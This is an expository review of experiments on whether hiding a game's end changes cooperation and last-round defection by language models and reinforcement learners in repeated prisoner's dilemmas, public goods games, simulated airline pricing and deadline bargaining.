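Hiding the end of a game can remove the last-round drop in cooperation, and it can also make agents cooperate more in every round, including the first. The students in Dal Bó's experiment showed both effects. By the fourth round of his longest games, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher with a random end than with a known one. About half of that gap was present in the first round, and the rest arose because cooperation fell more steeply when the end was known.

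In people, expecting defection in round four may also explain the gap in round one, since it gives a player less reason to cooperate earlier. Language models may also cooperate more from the start simply because the prompt mentions a possible future. An experimenter who compares only average cooperation rates can't tell whether hiding the end prevented any last-round defection.

### Ten rounds or at least ten

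The cleanest comparison, by Pal and colleagues (January 2026), used five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played one ten-round game against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 15 games per ending rule. The known-end prompt contained the sentence "The interaction lasts 10 rounds." The hidden-end prompt had "at least 10 rounds" instead. Both prompts gave the current round number and all earlier moves.

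When the end was hidden, all five models cooperated in every round of every game, 300 moves in total. When the end was known, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in each of its games, while the other four models always cooperated. GPT-5 defected on all six of its last moves with a known end and on none of the six with a hidden end, counting both copies in the game it played against itself.

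For GPT-5, hiding the end removed an endgame drop of 100 percentage points and changed nothing in the first nine rounds. Across all five models, last-round cooperation was 80% with the known end and 100% with the hidden end. GPT-5 accounts for this entire difference, so the pooled figures do not show a moderate effect on language models in general.

The 15 games per rule also provide narrower evidence than they appear to. Every game began with nine rounds of mutual cooperation, and the prompts called every partner "another agent", so a model read the same text in round ten whoever its partner was. GPT-5 therefore answered one prompt six times under each rule. Its split of six defections against none is unlikely to be due to chance. If the answers were independent and the ending rule made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about twice in a thousand tries. But the result was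 tested with only one wording and one history of play.

GPT-5's cooperation in round ten of the hidden-end games need not reflect goodwill towards its partner, since a self-interested player that expected more rounds would also have cooperated. GPT-5 defected when the prompt stated the number of rounds. Hiding the end seems to have kept it from recognising the last round, but there is no sign that this changed how it plays when it does recognise that round.

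### Four models without a drop

The other four models cooperated in round ten under both rules, so there was no last-round defection for hiding the end to remove. Pal and colleagues also ran a one-round game that helps explain this cooperation. They gave each model the same payoffs 50 times, did not mention rounds, and stated that it would not interact with the other agent again.

| Model | Cooperated in the one-round game | Cooperated in round ten, known end | Cooperated in round ten, hidden end |
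|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Llama cooperated even in the one-round game, so its cooperation in the last of ten rounds doesn't necessarily mean that it overlooked the end. The behavior of Claude and GPT-4o is harder to explain, because both always defected in the one-round game but cooperated in the last of ten rounds, where the incentives are the same.

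The models may not have noticed that round ten was the last. Pal and colleagues write that these models failed to defect when told that the round was final, but the prompt never called round ten final. It gave the total number of rounds near the top and the current round number near the bottom, with nine rounds of history in between. In Affonso's test, where several models did stop cooperating in the last round, the prompt gave both numbers together. Pal and colleagues also asked for a single character with no explanation, which kept the models from working through the problem in their answers. GPT-5 could still do so before answering, because it was run at high reasoning effort.

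Claude may also have cooperated in round ten because the previous nine rounds were mutually cooperative. A model that copies its partner's last move will cooperate whether or not it knows the game is about to end. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show Claude nine cooperative rounds and then state that there will be no further interaction. If Claude defected, it had probably missed the end in the original games, but if it cooperated, the history would be the better explanation.

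How these models respond to a hidden end also depends on their instructions. In another test, Pal and colleagues told the models only that the interaction lasted "several rounds" and added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points." With the added sentence, Claude and GPT-4o went from cooperating in all 50 first rounds to cooperating in none, and Gemini went from 41 to none. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in all 50.

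In this test, GPT-5 appears to pursue points the most consistently of the five models. It cooperates while a partner can still reciprocate and defects when that is no longer possible. Claude and GPT-4o, when told to maximise their points, defect at once and so lose the future cooperation of any partner that reciprocates. Hiding the end can't preserve cooperation in a model that responds to the instruction to maximise points by defecting from the start.

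### Dice against a fixed length

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, from June 2025, repeats Dal Bó's experiment with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. Kehan Zheng and two colleagues put 24 agents in each session, four per model. They kept Dal Bó's ending rules, under which a game either lasted a known one, two or four rounds or ended at random by a simulated die, with δ at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. The prompts closely followed the instructions given to the human subjects, and described each model as a UCLA undergraduate.

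The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for Dal Bó's students and for the models.

| Expected rounds | Students, known end | Students, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

The models cooperated 14 to 17 points more with the random end at every length, but this is hard to attribute to the prospect of future rounds because the gap also appears in the top row, where δ is 0. There the match is certain to end after one round, so both rules describe the same one-round game. The students treated the two versions alike, whereas the models cooperated about twice as often when they read the version with the die. Zheng and colleagues suggest that phrases about the future in the prompt may have influenced the models too strongly.

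The only published example prompt is for δ = 0.75, so readers can't check how clearly the models were told that a match with δ = 0 would stop after one round. Even if some models misunderstood this, the size of δ seems to have had little effect on how much the models cooperated. When δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the students' cooperation rose by 10 points, while the models' average hardly changed.

The two Claude models account for most of the difference between the rules. The next table gives unweighted averages of the cooperation rates that Zheng and colleagues report for each model.

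| Expected rounds | Two Claude models, known end | Two Claude models, random end | Other four models, known end | Other four models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 83% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 82% | 18% | 14% |

The random end had no consistent effect on the other four models. Two of them, o1 and DeepSeek R1, cooperated in at most 9% of moves under any rule, so there was little cooperation for a known end to reduce.

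Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 one-round matches with the known end and in all 32 with the die. When δ was 0.75, it cooperated in 98.7% of its moves, although its partners came from a pool that included o1 and R1. It must have kept cooperating with some partners that defected, even though the chance of more rounds gives no reason to cooperate with a partner that will defect regardless. Claude 3.5 seems to have responded more to the description of the game than to the game's incentives.

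Zheng and colleagues don't report cooperation round by round, so their results can't show whether hiding the end removed a drop in cooperation in the last round. The models' average cooperation rate of 24% in four-round games with a known end could mean 24% in every round, or 32% in each of the first three rounds and none in the last.

### More cooperation, with no last-round drop

In one test, a random end raised contributions even though the model showed no last-round defection. Po Han Teo reports this result in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), which uses open models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In his public goods game, each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the other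 three gain 1.2 in total.

The instruction-trained version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when Teo described a random end (with δ at 0.8) than when he announced ten rounds. The gap depended on temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. The smaller models contributed about the same under both rules, as did base models of every size, which were not trained to follow instructions.

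A self-interested player could have reason to contribute in the random-end game. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens until someone withholds, and nobody contributes after that, a player who withholds gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round. The player therefore does at least as well by contributing when δ is at least 0.5. The random-end game was shorter on average, so a longer expected game can't explain the larger contributions.

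The same model should then contribute less in a last round that it recognises, but Teo found no such drop. The 32-billion-parameter model's contributions rose by an average of 0.15 tokens a round across his settings, whereas contributions in the human experiment he used for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds. When he added "This is the final round" to the prompt, the model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one. He treats the exception as noise and doesn't give its size.

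Teo argues that the models respond to the kind of game rather than to the number of rounds left. The explanation draws on level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they reason about one another. A level-0 player has no strategy, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and so on. According to Teo, a model recognises the kind of game, retrieves a level of play it learned for that kind, and keeps to it. The large model therefore contributes less from the start when the prompt describes a game of fixed length than when it describes one with no fixed end.

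If an agent that worked out its incentives expected the others to stop contributing once someone withheld, it could contribute under either rule and then keep its tokens in round ten of the known game. If it expected full unravelling, it would contribute nothing in the known game. The large Qwen model did neither, but it did respond to other players. When Teo told it how much the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token of theirs, which is close to what people do.

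The test with the announced final round is weaker than it looks. The prompt Teo prints for it describes a ten-round game, lists only two past rounds, and states that this is the final round. If the models received it in that form, there was good reason to doubt the announcement, since the history implied that it was round three. The steady contributions in the full ten-round games are better evidence because the history in those games matched the announced length.

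Teo knows of Affonso's finding that some frontier models cooperate until the last round and then defect, and he suggests that backward induction may appear in models larger than those he tested. However, last-round defection alone doesn't require backward induction.

### Whether the stated chance matters

If a model responds only to the category of game, it should behave the same whether the chance of stopping is 1% or 50%. Teo used only one stopping chance, so his experiment can't test this. Pal and colleagues tried chances of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They described either a first round or one of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and asked each model 50 times what it would do next, rather than having it play full games.

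With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a self-interested player has clear reason to change only at the top of this range. When *h* is 0.2, starting with cooperation is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger rather than constant defection is above 1 in 7. When *h* is 0.5, starting with cooperation breaks even with defection if the partner is certain to play grim trigger, and does worse if there is any doubt.

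Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all four values. It defected after its partner had exploited it and cooperated in every other situation, a strategy called Forgiver. A partner can exploit this by defecting every round. Forgiver first cooperates, so the partner gets 5, then retaliates, so both get 1. After mutual defection it cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. The partner averages 3 points a round, the same as for steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first and the game may end before the 1. If *h* is 0.01, the partner's expected total is about 301 points from constant defection and 300 from cooperation. If *h* is 0.5, the totals are 7.3 and 6, so Claude's failure to adjust leaves it more open to exploitation.

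Llama 3.3 also didn't react to the size of the stopping probability, but it did react to whether the prompt stated one. When told that the game lasted "several rounds", it cooperated 13 times out of 50 after its partner had exploited it, and 28 times after mutual defection. When the prompt gave any chance of stopping, even 1%, it played almost exactly grim trigger, nearly always defecting after either side had defected. This is what Teo's account predicts, though the model and game here are different. Play with a partner that never defects would be the same under either prompt, because Llama always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation.

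Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did respond to the size of the chance. The table shows how many times out of 50 they cooperated.

| Model and situation | *h* = 0.01 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first round | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-5, first round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5, after mutual defection | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |

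Gemini became less likely to start by cooperating. Two tables in the paper's supplement both show a steady fall, but they disagree on the numbers, so the exact rates are uncertain. When *h* is 0.5, Gemini's first-round cooperation is 20% according to the counts and 46% according to the estimated strategies. GPT-5 still started by cooperating at every value of *h*, but at 0.5 it was much less likely to return to cooperation after a defection.

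GPT-4o always cooperated on its first move, whatever the stated chance. Pal and colleagues report that its predecessor, GPT-4, behaved very differently in earlier experiments by Akata and colleagues. GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt mentioned any chance of stopping, however small, but cooperated with a cooperative partner through all ten rounds of a game whose length it knew. Theory predicts the opposite, that cooperation is more likely when the end is random than when it is known.

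### Tournaments with a stated chance of stopping

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* tests a wider range of stopping chances, in full matches. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in 2025 with 24 players each, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases, and higher-scoring strategies received more copies in the next phase. The prompt gave the models the chance that the match would end after each round and told them to maximise their total score. The tournaments with the newer models had these cooperation rates:

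| Stopping chance | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini almost completely stopped cooperating when the chance of the game ending rose to 75%, as a self-interested player should. An agent that reacted only to whether the end was random would not have changed its behavior this way. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash also cooperated less as the chance rose, from 63% of the time at a 10% chance to 47% at a 25% chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at about 80%.

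Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as turning into an almost pure cooperator at a 75% stopping chance. Much of the rise in its cooperation rate, from 87% to 96%, is probably due to the larger share of first moves, which make up about three moves in four at 75% and one in ten at 10%. GPT-4o mini tends to start by cooperating and to retaliate when a partner exploits it, and a very short match gives it few occasions to retaliate. Its treatment of defectors hardly changed. After being exploited, it cooperated 16% of the time at a 10% stopping chance and 17% at 75%. Its mistake was to keep offering cooperation when partners were unlikely to return it. It disappeared from the population after the second phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen.

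The models explained each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the explanations. In the 75% tournament, Gemini referred to the time horizon in 146 of 148 classified explanations. GPT-4o mini did so in three of ten. In one case, it cited the 75% chance but cooperated anyway because doing so "could foster trust".

Attention to the horizon didn't always lead to good play. In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves where it mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where it didn't. But with a 25% chance of stopping, steady cooperation still earns more than defection against both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Gemini may have been trying to defect before the match ended, as people did in Duffy and colleagues' experiment. It may also have mentioned the end because it had already decided to defect. Its partners also differed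 between the two sets of moves, which may explain some of the gap.

These tournaments had no version with a known end, and each ran only once. They show that the stated chance of stopping can change how much a model cooperates overall, but not whether a random end prevents a drop in cooperation in the last round, because no player knew it was in the last round. The changing mix of partners also affects the averages, since a model that meets more defectors has more reason to defect.

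### Where each effect appears

In the experiments that compare a known end with a hidden or random one, the two effects appear in different models.

| Models | Cooperation from the start | Endgame drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Pal and colleagues) | No change | Hiding the end removed a drop of 100 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 (Pal and colleagues) | No change | No drop to remove |
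| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 (*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*) | About 50 points higher in one-round games with the random end | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and R1 (*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*) | No clear change in one-round games | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters, instruction-tuned (Teo) | 1.8 to 3.3 tokens higher overall with the random end | No drop to remove |
| Smaller and base Qwen 2.5 models (Teo) | No change | No drop to remove |

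GPT-5 is the only model here for which hiding the end was shown to prevent last-round defection. Other experiments with hidden ends can't be used to test this effect because they had no version with a known end for comparison. In Chupilkin's two-agent games, for example, no model attacked in period ten, but he didn't test models that knew period ten was the last.

More models would probably show the effect. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are obvious candidates for testing because they had large drops in Affonso's test, but nobody seems to have run them on the same game with a hidden end. So far, the case for hiding the end from language models rests on good theoretical reasons and one model's response to one prompt.

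The higher cooperation from the start has wider support and can also be worth more. When GPT-5 defects in the last round against a cooperator, the partner loses 3 points and the pair loses 1, however long the game lasts. In Teo's game, if all four members of a group contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in each of ten rounds, each would earn 11 to 20 tokens more in total. With a known end, his largest model contributed about 8 tokens in round ten. If every member had contributed nothing in that round, each would have lost fewer than 5 tokens.

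That gain depends on how a model responds to the description of the game, which varies between models. Mentioning a die raised cooperation in Claude 3.5, mentioning a chance of stopping ended it in GPT-4, and DeepSeek R1 defected almost regardless of the description. Switching from a known to a random end may therefore raise average cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged for reasons unrelated to the last round.

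## Reinforcement learners with and without a view of the clock

Language models start a game with expectations from their training text. Most reinforcement learners start with none, so they have to learn last-round defection from their own rewards. Whether they can learn it depends on what they observe.

### How a learner comes to defect in round ten

Many reinforcement learners estimate action values. A move's action value is the total reward from this round to the end of the episode if the learner makes that move now and the best available moves afterwards. Suppose the learner sees the round number and the previous moves, its partner plays tit-for-tat, and both have cooperated so far.

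In round ten, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. Cooperating in round nine earns 3 points and keeps the partner cooperative, so the learner can earn 5 by defecting in round ten, for a total of 8. Defecting in round nine earns 5 points, but the partner retaliates in round ten, where the learner can get at most 1, for a total of 6. The learner should therefore cooperate in round nine and defect in round ten.

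If the partner also learns to defect in round ten, defecting in round nine becomes the better choice, with a payoff of 6 against 4 for cooperating, as in the backward induction for a known end.

| Round and partner | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Round 10, partner plays tit-for-tat | 3 | 5 |
| Round 9, partner plays tit-for-tat | 8 | 6 |
| Round 9, partner will defect in round 10 regardless | 4 | 6 |
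| Round 8, partner will defect in round 10 regardless | 9 | 7 |
| Round 8, partner will defect in rounds 9 and 10 regardless | 5 | 7 |

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates these values from experience. After each move, it shifts the estimated value of that move towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the next round. Round ten has no next round, so its target is the reward alone, and the learner needs less experience to estimate it accurately than it does for earlier rounds. If all estimates start at zero, the first targets in round nine are 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one, the same as in a one-round game. Cooperating gets the higher target only once the learner values round ten over 2 points more after cooperating than after defecting (the true difference is 4). The estimates become accurate from the last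 round backwards, so this kind of learner can learn to defect in round ten before its estimates favour cooperating in round two.

Defection can then spread to earlier rounds without any reasoning about the partner. If the partner defects in round ten in a share *q* of episodes, cooperating in round nine is worth 8 − 4*q* on average, which falls below 6 once *q* exceeds one half. An agent with an explicit belief about its partner would switch at the same point. But *q* changes if the partner is learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner can correctly treat other agents as part of its environment when their behaviour is frozen, but not when all of them are learning at once. The values of 8 and 6 therefore stay fixed against a tit-for-tat program but hold only at one point in training against another learner.

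### A learner that sees only the previous moves

Without the round number, rounds two to ten look identical to the learner as long as both players cooperate, so it has a single value for defecting in all nine. Against tit-for-tat, one defection gains 2 points in round ten but loses 1 point in any of the other eight rounds, provided the learner then goes back to cooperating. Defecting in one of the nine rounds at random therefore loses two thirds of a point on average, so the learner does best to cooperate in all of them, including the last.

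The learner still experiences endings but can't predict them, so it acts as if the fixed end were random. Suppose that round one also looks like the other rounds, so that one transition in ten ends the episode. The Q-learning target for cooperating is then 3 in one case out of ten, and 3 plus the value of the next round in the other nine. On average, the estimate *V* settles where *V* = 3 + 0.9*V*, which gives *V* = 30. Each player in a pair that always cooperates can expect the same total in a random-end game with δ = 0.9, and that δ is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile against tit-for-tat.

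Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) give the general form of this argument in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that can't observe time perceives a fixed limit of *T* steps as a chance of ending at each step, which is 1/*T* if the agent stays in the same state throughout. The perceived chance also depends on how the agent behaves. If a situation comes up only late in the episode, the agent learns that the episode usually ends soon afterwards and can use the situation as a clock.

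One of their examples has the same structure as last-round defection but no partner. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point in every later step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this plan, but one that doesn't can't tell which step is last, so in a long episode it does best never to jump.

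Pardo and colleagues found the same difference in trained agents. In one simulated task, a hopping robot earned reward for moving forward in episodes of 300 steps. Agents that saw the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, when a fall could no longer reduce their reward. Agents without that information did not learn to do this. In a pole-balancing task, the agents' value estimates fell steadily towards the end of the episode if they saw the remaining time and stayed constant if they didn't. This supports using a falling value estimate as a sign that a learner is tracking time.

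### Training past the time limit

Experimenters often stop an episode only to reset the simulation and give the learner more varied experience. The time limit is then part of the training setup, not the game, but training software may still treat it as a real ending, after which the learner can earn nothing more. According to Pardo and colleagues, this is a common mistake.

The remedy from Pardo and colleagues relies on bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate using another. Q-learning does this when it adds the estimated value of the next round to the reward. At a time limit, ordinary software adds nothing, but their remedy adds the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped, as though play continued from there.

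In the repeated dilemma, this removes the reason to defect in round ten. Suppose that the learner sees only the previous moves, plays against tit-for-tat, and multiplies future rewards by 0.9 for each round of delay. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points. Without bootstrapping, the round-ten targets are 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. With it, they are

- 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating, and
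- 5 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 29.3 for defecting once and then making peace.

Hiding the round number and bootstrapping at the limit therefore have different effects. When the round number is hidden, one transition in ten still ends the game, so with this discounting the learner gives the next round a weight of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A learner that also bootstraps at the limit treats no transition as an ending and gives the next round the full 0.9. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot this way on episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

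Bootstrapping works badly if the round number stays in the input. The learner would have to add the value of round eleven, which is more or less arbitrary because the learner has never played that round or updated its value. The method also trains the agent for a game without an end. If the real game stops after ten rounds, an agent that has learned to cooperate throughout earns 2 points less against tit-for-tat than it could have. Someone who wants to prevent last-round defection may accept that loss. But anyone who reports that a learner cooperated in the last round should say how the training code treated the time limit, because bootstrapping trains the learner as if the game continued after that round.

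### Fixed episodes in earlier work

Much of the earlier work on learners in the repeated dilemma has no last round. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) notes that past research on opponent shaping used the infinitely repeated game, where researchers can calculate the value of a policy exactly. In that game, a discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less and has the same effect on a player's incentives as the continuation probability δ. Garrido-Merchán calls this difference in notation the most frequent source of confusion between the two fields.

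In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study Q-learners that see only the previous round and play against copies of themselves. The learners begin by always defecting. If their initial estimates of the value of cooperating are optimistic enough, they switch first to a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection, and then to Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Two Pavlov players that make the same move in the first round cooperate in every round after that.

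However, Pavlov is stable only if γ is greater than the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 2/2, so γ would have to be above 1, which is impossible. The result therefore doesn't carry over to the game used here, even if the game has no end. A footnote in the paper also describes the discount factor as the probability of the game ending, when it should be the probability of the game continuing.

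Hiding the round number doesn't by itself make learners cooperate. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, trained an agent that saw only the previous round of an endless dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate regardless of what had happened before. Against a copy of itself, it quickly learned to always defect. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) uses a six-round dilemma in which the agents also see only the previous moves, and cites earlier findings that two ordinary learners end up always defecting. Neither pair would show a drop in cooperation at the end of the game, because both would already be defecting.

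The method that gives *Best Response Shaping* its name does produce cooperation, in the form of tit-for-tat. It trains the agent against an opponent that searches possible sequences of moves for the most profitable reply to the agent's policy. If the search extends to the sixth round, the opponent should defect there, but the agent can't respond by changing only its sixth move, because its input doesn't identify that round.

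Jiralerspong and Gidel wrote a note advising the organisers of a competition in which simulated countries negotiate over climate policy. They warned that constant defection is the only equilibrium of the repeated dilemma when the number of steps is fixed. They suggested drawing episode lengths at random, for example from a geometric distribution, which gives an episode the same chance of ending at every step. This might at least prevent "any weird behavior in the last period", but they didn't test it.

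They also proposed a check that would work well for last-round defection. The experimenter freezes the trained agents and trains a new learner against them. If the new learner earns substantially more than the agent it replaced, the original agents had not reached an equilibrium. Against a frozen agent that plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, a new learner that sees the round number should earn 2 points more by defecting in round ten. That difference would measure how much an agent with a clock can gain by exploiting one without.

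Outside simple games, a defection may take more than one move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) treats cooperativeness as a property of whole policies, because choices in such settings extend over time. An experimenter testing for last-round defection therefore has to look for a change in behaviour over the last stretch of an episode.

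### Two airlines and a departure date

Few experiments compare the same learners with and without access to the time step. The most direct comparison is in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024), which simulates two airlines selling tickets for the same route over 20 steps. In each step, both airlines choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and customers divide between them based on those prices. Each airline starts with 8,800 tickets, and any left after step 20 are worthless. In the main experiments, the learners see the latest prices, both inventories and the time step.

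Cooperation between the airlines is collusion, since together they keep prices high at their customers' expense. Within a single step, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives approximate profits, calculated from the study's demand formula, at the joint-monopoly price of 1.925 (high) and the competitive price of 1.693 (low). The airline's own profit is listed first.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
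|---|---|---|
| **Airline prices high** | 337, 337 | 216, 410 |
| **Airline prices low** | 410, 216 | 302, 302 |

An airline that undercuts a high-priced rival gains about 73 in that step. If the rival responds with low prices, the airline loses about 35 in each later step. The game ends after step 20, so the rival cannot respond to undercutting in that step.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of deep Q-network (DQN) learners and 100 pairs of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learners. DQN uses a neural network to learn action values, much as in the ten-round example. PPO adjusts the probability of each action directly. They measured collusion with an index based on profits over the whole episode, where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is a joint monopoly. Both kinds of learner first settled near competitive prices, while they were still making many random moves, and then raised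 prices gradually over many episodes. In the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN.

After training, the DQN pairs raised their prices together during an episode, then both undercut near the end. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that these agents had learned that late undercutting goes unpunished, but had not applied the same reasoning back to the start of the episode. They suggest that agents that explore mostly at random are unlikely to discover the whole chain of backward induction.

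The PPO pairs, by contrast, opened at high prices and gradually undercut each other, but their prices were still at a collusive level when the episode ended. They saw the same clock as the DQN pairs, so seeing the clock makes last-round defection possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Unsold tickets could be another reason for the late price cuts, but not the only one. An airline that always charges the joint-monopoly price sells 365 tickets a step and has 1,500 left at departure, so it might cut its price near the end to clear its stock. But Friedrich and colleagues also trained DQN pairs without inventory limits, and those pairs undercut near the end too.

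Agents that undercut earlier in the episode faced mild retaliation. When the experimenters forced one DQN agent to cut its price in step 1 or step 9, its rival responded with a small cut, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. Over the episode, the agent that deviated broke even and its rival lost 0.2% of its profit, so retaliation was about strong enough to cancel the gain from undercutting. An agent that undercuts in the last step faces no retaliation, because the episode ends before its rival can respond.

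Friedrich and colleagues also varied episode length, and both kinds of learner colluded more in longer episodes. They attribute this to the greater opportunity to punish. At least for DQN, part of the effect could be arithmetic. If a pair undercuts in the last two steps whatever the episode's length, those steps make up 20% of a ten-step episode but only 5% of a forty-step one, so the index rises with length even if nothing else changes.

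### What happened when the time step was hidden

In one further test, Friedrich and colleagues hid the time step from the learners, and in another they hid the rival's inventory.

| What the learners saw | Collusion index, PPO | Collusion index, DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Everything except the rival's inventory | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Everything except the time step | 0.36 | 0.19 |

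Hiding the clock slightly reduced cooperation between the sellers, although preventing late defection should increase it, other things equal. Friedrich and colleagues see no significant difference in the agents' behaviour. Training on a very large number of parallel episodes had a much larger effect, leading PPO learners to price competitively from start to finish.

The index averages over all 20 steps, so it can't show what happened at the end of the episode. For example, a hypothetical DQN pair that scores 0.256 in each of the first 18 steps and 0 in the last two would average 0.23. If hiding the clock led the pair to score 0.19 in every step, the index would fall to 0.19 even though the late undercutting had disappeared. Checking whether something like this happened would require the time-blind pairs' prices at each step of an episode, but Friedrich and colleagues instead show how those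 pairs' prices changed over training.

The learners may also have been able to work out the time step from their own inventory, which they could still see. This is an inference from the set-up, and the study doesn't test it. The simulated market has no random element, and the trained DQN agents make no random moves when tested, so a given pair follows the same path in every test episode. Until the tickets sell out, each inventory level on that path occurs at only one step. Without a fixed path, inventory would be an ambiguous guide to time. An airline that sells 365 tickets a step has 2,230 left after eighteen steps, while one that sells 440 a step at the competitive price has 2,200 left after fifteen.

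If the agents did use inventory in this way, hiding the time step removed only the more convenient way to track time, so the index would be expected to change little. A better test would hide the time step in the market without inventory limits, where the learners would see only the latest prices. They could still infer the time from prices that rose steadily through the episode, though Friedrich and colleagues found flatter price curves in that market.

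### Memory as a clock

Pardo and colleagues note that learners that aren't given the remaining time can partly compensate with memory, for example by seeing several past observations at once or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

Opponent-shaping agents are a useful case because they need long memories. They learn to account for how their own behaviour changes what a partner learns, so they have to follow that partner over many episodes. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, gave such agents a recurrent network and had them play a repeated dilemma against ordinary learners. Each learner updated its policy after every episode, while the shaping agent remembered the whole series of episodes. The shaping agent did not see the round number, only the previous moves or, in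 the first round of an episode, a start marker.

Early in the series, the shaping agents led their partners to cooperate, and there was little defection. Towards the end, the shaping agents exploited their partners. Agents trained with an older shaping method defected from the beginning and earned less.

The last episode of a series is like the last round of a single game, because whatever the partner learns from it comes too late to affect the shaping agent's reward. An agent that counted the episodes would therefore have reason to wait until the last one to exploit its partner.

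It isn't certain that these agents were counting episodes. Every episode opened with the same start marker, so an agent trained on series of one length needed only to count the markers. But the agents may instead have been watching their partners and started to exploit them once the partners had become cooperative enough, which would also tend to happen late in the series. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing trained agents on series of different lengths. An agent that counts would begin to exploit its partner after the usual number of episodes, however many remained, while an agent that watches its partner would begin earlier with a partner that learned to cooperate faster.

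After training with a mixture of ordinary learners and other shaping agents, two shaping agents cooperated when they met. They had to work out from the moves alone what kind of partner they faced. Meulemans and colleagues report average rewards for these meetings, and a defection in the final rounds of a long series could easily go unnoticed in an average.

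## Negotiations with a deadline

A deadline gives negotiators an opportunity like the one in the last round of a repeated dilemma. Whoever makes the final offer can demand nearly everything, because the other side has no time for a counter-offer. The other side can still refuse, but then both lose the deal. Hiding the deadline can therefore change how the parties divide the gains and whether they agree at all.

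### The last offer

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players move at once, so an agent can exploit its partner in the last round without the partner's consent. In bargaining, the responder sees the offer first and can reject it. Suppose two self-interested players take turns proposing how to divide $100, and both know which round is the last. If the responder rejects the offer in that round, it gets nothing, so it should accept even a cent. The final proposer can therefore claim almost all of the $100.

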